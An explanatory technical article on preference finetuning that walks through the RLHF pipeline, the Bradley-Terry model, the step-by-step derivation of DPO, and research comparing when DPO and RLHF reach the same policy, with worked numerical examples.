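# Preference finetuning: how DPO-style methods relate to RLHF and to each other

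## What is preference finetuning, and how does RLHF work?

Preference finetuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of its possible responses are better. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and usually after supervised finetuning (SFT), where it learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022. RLHF first fits a separate model to predict the judgements, then trains the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which replaces both stages with a single loss on the same judgements and uses no reinforcement learning. Many variants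 followed. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same target model, but whether they reach it in practice depends on the data, the judgements and the models involved.

In preference finetuning, the language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written π. For a prompt x, it gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each conditional on the tokens before it. These probabilities are tiny, e.g. about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a response of 100 tokens that each have probability one half. The formulas therefore use logarithms, and ratios between one model's probability and another's.

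### Why comparisons, and whose?

SFT needs someone to write a good answer to every prompt. This usually costs more than having someone judge finished answers, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, and for some tasks nobody can do it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person can hardly demonstrate the sequence of joint movements the robot needs, but anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. The contractors who did this took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

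Imitation also has a weakness that paying for more demonstrations would not fix. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the SFT loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Scoring each answer out of ten would avoid these problems if people could score reliably. In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

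The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser). In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and drafts one. The rejected response tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The label records only which response won, not by how much or whether the tone or the ready-made draft was the reason.

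For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired and screened about 40 contractors to judge the model's outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Poor training cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the researchers on the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other at about the same rate, 73%.

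Since then, language models have taken over much of the judging. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes several arrangements: an off-the-shelf model that compares responses (RLAIF), a model that criticises and revises responses under a list of written principles (Constitutional AI), and a policy that judges its own outputs (self-rewarding models). AI judges are cheap and repeatable, but they have biases, and a policy can learn the biases of any judge, human or AI. Song lists studies in which AI judges favoured long responses, the response that came first, and responses from their own model family. People have such biases too. In the larger models of Stiennon and colleagues, length differences explained about a third of the gap between the preference-trained and the supervised summarisers.

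### From comparisons to a reward

Since judges disagree, a model of their choices has to put out probabilities. Nearly all the methods here start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes the chance that one response beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

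The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating who will win from the difference between two players' points. For a rough sense of scale, if all pairs were equally hard and labellers chose independently, the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers would mean that each picked the favoured response about 84% of the time, which is a reward gap of about 1.6.

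The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 5 and 3 give the same prediction as rewards of 0 and −2, and adding any constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't show how good a response is in absolute terms.

The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies how people make mistakes. Its probability of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but a tired labeller misclicks at some constant rate however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The standard loss for language models omits this correction.

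### The RLHF pipeline

The version that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT became the template.

It begins with supervised finetuning (SFT). Labellers wrote demonstrations, and the dataset held about 13,000 training prompts. Training minimises −log π(y|x) averaged over the demonstrations, which makes the written answers more probable. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy and continues to change, while another stays frozen as the reference model π_ref, which is used to measure how far the policy has drifted.

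Next comes the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fitted it by maximum likelihood: they looked for the rewards under which the labellers' actual choices were most probable. For one pair the loss is

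−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept all pairs from a prompt together in one training step. In cross-validation, reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers they had not seen with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agree with each other, so the reward model seems to predict a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would.

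In the last step the policy learns to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. For prompts x from a dataset and responses y from the policy itself, RLHF maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), summed over all responses y.

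It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts its weight on responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The constant β sets the price. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, with rewards 2 and 0, and a reference model that picks each half of the time:

| Share of the better response | Expected reward | KL | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
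| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 73% | 1.46 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 0.37 | 1.76 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.93 | 0.61 |

With a small β, the policy should switch almost entirely to the better response. With β = 2, the best of these four policies gives the better response 73% of the time, and always giving it is worse than not training the policy.

The KL penalty can hold the policy back from responses that r scores higher, which is reasonable because r is only a fitted estimate. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps it near the kind of responses the reward model was trained on. Far from those responses, a high reward may be meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

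RLHF estimates this objective from samples, because computing it exactly would require averaging both terms over every response the policy could write. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current policy. It makes their tokens more likely where the outcome was better than a second network (the critic) predicted, and less likely where it was worse. PPO also clips each update to limit how much the policy changes in one step. It keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the critic. Later algorithms such as GRPO don't use a critic.

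OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a slightly more complex objective than the textbook one. Plain PPO training made the model worse on several public language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term that rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well. Theoretical comparisons with DPO generally leave this term out.

### How the method developed

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. They collected human judgements, trained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to train it, and teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of human time.

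Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the same method to a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and added the KL penalty, which earlier work on dialogue had used. The model learned to continue text in a given style from 5,000 comparisons. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 labels, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers liked that, perhaps because looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy.

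Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a data quality problem. They trained labellers closely, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and used larger models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

Ouyang and colleagues then widened the task from summaries to almost anything that customers asked of OpenAI's models. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, but that figure includes the gains from SFT. Against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model it won about 73%, which is a fairer measure of what preference finetuning added.

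### Three questions for comparing methods

We can compare RLHF, DPO and related methods by the data they need, whose responses the policy trains on, and what they optimise.

Preference data may be pairs of responses, longer rankings, or scores for single responses. RLHF can also use unlabelled prompts, because the reward model can score whatever the policy writes. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning step on about 31,000 such prompts. The original DPO method learns only from labelled pairs.

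Training is offline if the policy learns from a fixed dataset of responses, which other models or people may have written. It is iterative if, for a few rounds, the policy writes new responses, a judge labels them, and training resumes on the new batch. It is online if the current policy writes the responses throughout training. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that modern training runs many rounds of feedback and optimisation, with DPO as one of several possible optimisers.

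Some older papers use "offline" differently. Ziegler and colleagues call their data collection "offline" when people labelled only samples from the original model. PPO still drew fresh responses from the changing policy at every step. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline because they sent comparisons out for labelling in large batches between rounds of retraining, which is closer to what others call iterative. By the definitions above, the reinforcement learning step of RLHF is online in both papers, even where the reward model was trained on old comparisons. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) further divides online methods into on-policy, where the model being updated wrote the responses, and off-policy, where a different model wrote them.

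Preference data can differ in who writes the responses and who labels them, and a phrase like "human preference data" doesn't make clear whether humans did the writing, the labeling, or both. In the InstructGPT comparisons, humans labeled text that models wrote. Stiennon and colleagues also included human-written summaries among the candidates. A self-rewarding model both writes the responses and judges them. An AI judge can also label a fixed set of old responses, in which case the training is offline even if the labels are new. If a comparison between two methods changes both the writer and the judge, readers can't tell which change made the difference.

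A method's loss can look quite unlike the goal its designers had in mind. RLHF explicitly maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) starts from the same objective to explain DPO, although the resulting loss involves no reward model and no sampling.

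## How does DPO follow from the RLHF objective?

For any reward function, a formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. DPO rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits that reward to preference pairs with the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model. The derivation has four steps and relies on some assumptions.

### Step 1: the best policy for a given reward

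Take a prompt x and a reward function r. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can write the whole RLHF objective as one average:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π.

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This looks like the KL divergence between π and the expression it is divided by, except that the latter doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing by the sum fixes that. The sum is called the partition function:

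Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all responses y,

and the resulting distribution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the RLHF objective equals

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. It is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

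This step assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A real network is more constrained because it uses the same weights for every prompt. The derivation also assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. If it gave some response zero probability, the optimal policy would too, whatever the reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1:

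| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Optimal probability (previous row ÷ 2.15) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| log(π*/π_ref) | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 |

The third row adds up to Z = 2.15. C has the highest reward, but B is slightly more probable under the optimal policy because the reference model makes B three times as likely as C. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.06 and a KL divergence of 0.30, so it scores 0.77 on the objective, which is log Z. Staying at the reference model scores 0.50. Always answering C scores −0.30 because its KL penalty is log 10 = 2.30. The optimum changes with β, and C's probability is 66% at β = 0.5 but only 13% at β = 5.

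The formula is older than DPO. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, trained simulated robot arms by multiplying the current policy's probability of each action by an exponential function of its reward, normalising, and fitting a new policy to the result. Their method is only a precursor because it had no KL penalty or fixed reference model. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, followed a 2010 derivation to derive the formula from a limit on the KL divergence from the policy that had collected the data. Their exponent contains the advantage instead of the reward. The advantage is how much better an outcome was than expected in that situation.

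*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) applied the result to language models a year before DPO. It interprets the reference model as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and π* as the updated belief. The proof is now standard, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes it only "for completeness".

The formula alone doesn't give us a usable policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Peng and colleagues avoided computing this sum by sampling actions and training the policy to imitate them, with larger weights on those that turned out well. That requires a reward for each sample, but in preference finetuning we only have comparisons.

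### Step 2: from a policy back to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* solves the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This algebraic step requires only finite rewards and positive probabilities. The first term is the implicit reward of π*. The second term is unknown, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

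In the example, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding log Z = 0.77 to each recovers the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Even without Z, we can recover the reward gap between C and A, since 1.23 − (−0.77) = 2.

The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so a less likely response can have a higher implicit reward. The optimal policy gives B more probability than C, but C's implicit reward is higher by 1, which matches the difference in their actual rewards.

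*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that DPO loses no generality by using only rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref). Call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, because a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels when we divide by Z. Each group of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that has this form, the one for which Z = 1. In the example, its rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. The theorem covers every reward function, as long as π can be any distribution and π_ref is never zero.

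### Step 3: the preference model

If we insert the expression from step 2 for both rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and drops out:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

This step requires that people (or AI judges) choose according to the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function. The formula for π* doesn't depend on this assumption and works for any reward.

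The cancellation also requires that both responses answer the same prompt. Scoring a single response, or comparing answers to two different prompts, would leave Z(x) in the formula. Z(x) also cancels when more than two responses to the same prompt are ranked. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives a version for this case using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, but Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, says people use it far less.

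### Step 4: the loss

We don't know π*, but we do have preference pairs that depend on it. So DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and looks for the policy under which the observed choices are most probable. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))),

or −log σ(βh), where h is the log-ratio margin. Computing it takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response under the policy and under the reference model. Each is a sum over the tokens of a response that already exists.

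Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so h = 0 and the loss is log 2 = 0.69 for every pair. For the pair of C and A from the example, 88% of judgements should favour C under the Bradley-Terry model. Averaged over such judgements, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.37 at a margin of 2, and 0.49 at a margin of 4. The minimum is at exactly 2, the true reward gap, because the 12% of judgements that favour A keep the margin from growing further. Similarly, comparisons of B and A fix their margin at 1. These two margins and the rule that probabilities sum to 1 determine the whole policy, which is again 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

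This last step assumes that the policy can represent the optimum and that the preference pairs contain enough information to find it. These conditions determine whether DPO and RLHF produce the same model. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu et al., 2025) goes further and disputes that the loss has π* as its target.

### What does training do to each pair?

The gradient of the loss, written with r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy, is

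−β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))].

Training moves against the gradient. The bracket on the right therefore pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1, which Lambert labels "how wrong". At the start it is 0.5 for every pair. If the policy comes to rank a pair correctly by a reward gap of 2, the weight drops to 0.12. If it ranks the pair wrongly by 2, the weight is 0.88, so this pair counts more than seven times as much. (The derivation in the paper's appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses. The version in its main text is the one given here.)

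Because the reference model is frozen, it has no gradient. It affects training only through the weight in the DPO gradient, which sets how much each preference pair counts at each step.

β affects how quickly the weight fades. With β = 1, a log-ratio margin of 2 gives a reward gap of 2. With β = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the margin has to reach 20 before the weight falls to 0.12. In other words, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 500 million. That sounds extreme, but over responses of 100 tokens it comes to an average shift of 0.2 per token in the log-probability difference. A small β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, as it does in RLHF.

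Unlikelihood training, a simpler method, shows why the weight matters. It raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without any such weight. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, the method can keep reducing its loss forever by making rejected responses less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a model trained this way to summarize Reddit posts wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

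DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so training can make the chosen response less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

### In what sense does DPO fit a reward model?

The DPO loss is the reward model loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. Lambert says people often mistakenly think of DPO as training a policy directly, when "DPO is learning a reward model at its core". Both descriptions are right, because the same network is both the policy and the reward model. After training, we can sample from it as a language model or use its log-ratios to score responses that someone else wrote. The network is already the optimal policy for its implicit reward, so DPO doesn't need the search for a good policy that follows reward modeling in RLHF.

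The proof in step 2 shows that some policy expresses each reward, but not that training on a finite dataset will find that policy, so it doesn't settle how good the implicit reward model is. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several studies of how well implicit rewards generalise. The title of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) implies that language models do poorly in this role.

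DPO drops two of the four networks that PPO keeps in memory, the reward model and the critic. It still needs the reference model, but because the dataset is fixed, we can compute that model's log-probabilities once before training and then unload it. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory. DPO also doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it avoids the slow step of generating responses token by token.

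In the original DPO recipe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, and people label which one they prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* instead reused public datasets, whose responses came from other models. When the SFT model that produced the responses was unavailable, it used a language model finetuned on the preferred responses as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data but doesn't remove it.

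Skipping the sampling also changes the role of β. During RLHF, practitioners can measure the KL divergence on fresh samples and adjust the penalty if the policy drifts too far. DPO never measures this divergence, and according to Lambert, β and the dataset together determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model.

### The 2023 experiments

*Direct Preference Optimization* compared DPO with PPO and other methods on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

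The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, starting from two to eight tokens of a real review. The policy was GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure how well each method optimised the objective. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used all six pairs from each set, labelling the continuation with the higher classifier score as preferred. They then did 22 training runs with different methods and settings and plotted reward against KL divergence.

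DPO got the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat even the versions of PPO that could query the classifier directly, although DPO itself saw only preference pairs. The gap shows how far these PPO runs fell short of their own optimum, not that DPO has a better objective. By step 1, a perfect optimiser with the true reward would reach π*, and no policy with the same KL divergence can get a higher reward. Better tuning of PPO might have closed some of the gap. The labels had none of the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so step 3 did not strictly hold, but DPO still did well.

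The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries. With β barely tuned, DPO won about 61% of the time, and PPO won 57%, both at sampling temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of GPT-J before finetuning, while DPO's held up better.

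The DPO paper also compares GPT-4's judgments with people's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's best ones 58% of the time, in a sample of 272 with a margin of error of about six points. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked simply which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. The main results use the second prompt because it agreed better with people overall. A 54% win rate under a GPT-4 judge is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the human comparison is more convincing.

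The paper then tested both summarisers on news articles, without further training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's in 26%, even though PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts that might have helped it with unfamiliar text. The test used one dataset, and the paper calls the result initial evidence.

The third task, single-turn dialogue, used Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the chosen responses in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses. It did about as well as or better than sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that takes far too much compute for everyday use.

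This comparison had no working PPO model. The team tried a public one but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they treated the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO. The dialogue result shows that DPO worked on real preference data, but it provides little evidence about how DPO compares with well-tuned RLHF.

DPO took several months to catch on. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the paper came out in May 2023, and that it took them until about the autumn to find the right data and settings for DPO, including surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released that October, was the first of many popular models to use DPO, and Llama 3 Instruct followed in 2024.

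## When do DPO and RLHF end at the same model?

DPO and RLHF produce exactly the same policy if these conditions hold:

- Judges choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model.
- The preference pairs cover all the relevant responses and connect them, either directly or through chains of comparisons.
- There is unlimited data.
- Both methods find the exact optimum of whatever they optimise.
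- Both use the same β and the same reference model.
- The reward model and the policy have matching classes. A model's class is the set of functions it can represent with some choice of weights. The classes match if every reward function in the reward model's class is the implicit reward of some policy in the policy's class, and vice versa, ignoring constants that depend only on the prompt.

No real training run meets all of these conditions. Exact optimisation, a shared β and matching classes are enough for DPO and RLHF to end at the same model, provided the preference loss has a single minimum. With Bradley-Terry labels, coverage and unlimited data as well, that model is π*, provided the policy class contains π*.

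### The proof for matching classes

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) first showed that matching classes lead to equally good policies. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves this in a few lines.

The first stage of RLHF finds the reward function in its class with the lowest loss on the preference pairs. DPO minimises the same loss on the same data, but over the implicit rewards of its policies. If the two classes of reward functions are the same, both methods find the same reward function, r̂. DPO training ends there, because r̂ is the implicit reward of its final policy.

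RLHF still has to find the best policy for r̂. By the derivation of DPO, this is the policy whose implicit reward equals r̂, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO has already found that policy, and RLHF can reach it because the policy class contains it.

This argument holds even if r̂ is wrong. If the judges had chosen at random, or if neither class contained the truth, the two methods would still produce the same policy, though it would be a bad one.

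Using the same β in both methods matters. In the example with responses A, B and C, DPO with β = 1 gives C a probability of 34%. RLHF with the same rewards but β = 0.5 in its second stage gives C 66%.

Requiring the reward model and policy classes to match is also a strong requirement. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy. Even a reward model and a policy of the same size can differ in what they represent, because the reward model outputs a single score for a finished response and the policy outputs a probability for every token.

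### What happens when a class doesn't contain the answer?

Shi and colleagues keep the assumptions of unlimited data, Bradley-Terry labels and exact optimisation, but let the reward and policy classes differ. They score each final policy by the RLHF objective, using the judges' true reward instead of a fitted one. The reward class is realizable if it contains the true reward, and the policy class is realizable if it contains π*.

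All four combinations appear in a small example that Shi and colleagues use, with variations, in their proofs. A prompt has three possible responses. D and E are good, with a reward of 12 each, and F is bad, with a reward of 0. The reference model picks each response a third of the time, and β = 1.

A restricted reward model must give F the average of D's and E's rewards, and a restricted policy must give F the average of their log-ratios. It's as if D were a short good answer, E a long good answer and F a bad answer of medium length, and the model could only learn about length. The restricted policy's log-ratios for D and E can also differ by at most 4.

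The best possible score is 11.6, and the two methods get these scores:

| Restricted model | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Policy only | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Reward model only | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Both, in the same way | 8.0 | 8.0 |

With no restriction, both methods reach π*, which gives D and E half the probability each and F almost none.

If the policy class is misspecified but the reward model class is not, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. Its reward model learns the true rewards, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy in the class. In the example, the restricted policy can only make F unlikely by heavily favouring one of the good answers. One of the best policies it can represent gives 87% to D, 12% to F and 2% to E (rounded).

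DPO doesn't find this policy because it fits the implicit reward that best predicts the judges' choices. D and E win equally often against each other, which pulls their log-ratios together. D's wins over F push the policy towards D, and E's wins over F push it equally hard towards E. These effects cancel out, so the policy stays at the reference model and writes the bad answer a third of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO ends at the same policy in this example, even with a sampler that other researchers designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

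If only the reward class is misspecified, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. In the three-response example, the same conflict makes the restricted reward model give every response the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy at the reference model. DPO recovers π* because it trains an unrestricted policy directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model.

If both classes are misspecified but match, RLHF and offline DPO tie, by the proof above. Online DPO can beat both, as Shi and colleagues show by changing the rewards of D, E and F to 24, 12 and 0. Offline DPO and RLHF then give D a probability of 59% and score 15.6. Online DPO gives D 87% and scores 20.3, the highest score this class allows. As the policy gives D more probability, it rarely generates E, so comparisons between E and F become rare in its own samples and stop pulling the policy away from D. RLHF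 doesn't benefit this way here because its reward model is trained only on the reference model's responses.

Neither RLHF nor DPO always wins when both classes are misspecified and one contains the other. Shi and colleagues construct examples in both directions. In one, D and E have a reward of 1, F has 0, and β = 0.1. The reward model can represent only a single reward function, which wrongly ranks E below F. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because favouring D happens to be better than staying at the reference model. In another, RLHF has the more flexible reward model but loses to DPO by about 0.000005. These examples don't show which method is likely to win in practice, or by how much.

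Shi and colleagues conclude that, in general, the method with the better reward model, whether separate or implicit, produces the better policy. But "better" can't just mean better at predicting choices, since the reward model that ranks E below F predicts them worse than a constant would. For reward classes that fit inside the policy's class, they work out a more suitable measure in an appendix, the squared error in reward differences on pairs sampled from the policy that the reward model leads to. By this measure, errors matter little on responses that the final policy never produces, but can matter a lot on those it produces most often.

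### A geometric view of misspecification

DPO's expected loss on a pair has two parts. One comes from the judges' inconsistency, and no model can remove it. The other is the KL divergence from the true choice probabilities to the predicted ones. DPO therefore finds the model in its class whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by this divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

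If the class contains the truth, the smallest distance is zero, and it doesn't matter how often each pair appears. Otherwise, the fit trades off errors on some pairs against errors on others, and common pairs count for more. In the example with D, E and F, all three pairs were equally common. If the judges' preferences stay the same but comparisons of D with F become three times as common as each of the others, the restricted DPO policy moves from a third each to 52% for D, 18% for E and 30% for F.

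*Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2026) gives a similar diagnosis, which Shi and colleagues describe as a geometric characterisation. A misspecified reward model in RLHF is just as sensitive to the mix of preference pairs. However, RLHF then searches separately for a policy with high reward, whereas DPO's fitted model is already the final policy.

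### Why is the policy's target harder to learn?

A reward model scores finished responses, but a policy chooses one token at a time, often long before it is clear how good the response will be. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy as

π*(token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) · exp(q*/β).

For the last token of a response, q* is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token,

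q* = β log E[exp(q*(next token)/β)], with the next token drawn from the reference model.

So q* combines the reward with the way the reference model tends to continue.

Suppose a response consists of an opening word and an answer, and β = 1. A right answer earns a reward of 2 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the opening. The reference model gets the answer right 50% of the time after "Carefully" and 10% of the time after "Obviously", so q* is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43 for "Carefully" and log(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49 for "Obviously". If the reference model uses both openings equally often, the optimal policy starts with "Carefully" 72% of the time.

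The reward model only has to recognise right answers, while the policy also has to reflect which openings tend to lead to them. In RLHF, the preference labels only have to train the reward model, and the policy learns the consequences for each token through reinforcement learning on fresh samples. In DPO, the policy has to learn both which answers are right and which openings tend to lead to them from the preference pairs.

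Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, which would explain why a small reward model often works well enough. They report that Swamy and colleagues had already suggested that RLHF benefits when the reward is simpler than the optimal policy, an idea that later became central to explanations of why online training works.

### How much data does each method need?

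With limited data, a method can learn a model that is far from the truth even if its model class contains the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which this hurts DPO more than RLHF, although the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. The policy writes two tokens, and d numerical features describe each choice. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its features, and the reward for the second has a simple form that is given to both methods. The error is the mean squared error in the predicted reward gaps over the n preference pairs in the dataset.

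A reward model can reach an error of order k log d / n, where n is the number of preference pairs and k is the number of features, out of d, that affect the reward. DPO's error is at least of order d/n however the policy is fitted, because the first token's target includes q*, which mixes in the reference model's likely continuations and can depend on all d features. With d = 1,000, k = 50 and a million pairs, these formulas give about 0.00035 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO, leaving out unknown constants. Setting k to 5% of d is plausible, since Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features.

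Reaching the theorem's k log d / n rate requires fitting the reward model by searching for the best set of k features, which generally takes too much computation. Practitioners instead use ordinary maximum likelihood, which has a guarantee of order d/n in this setting, the same as DPO.

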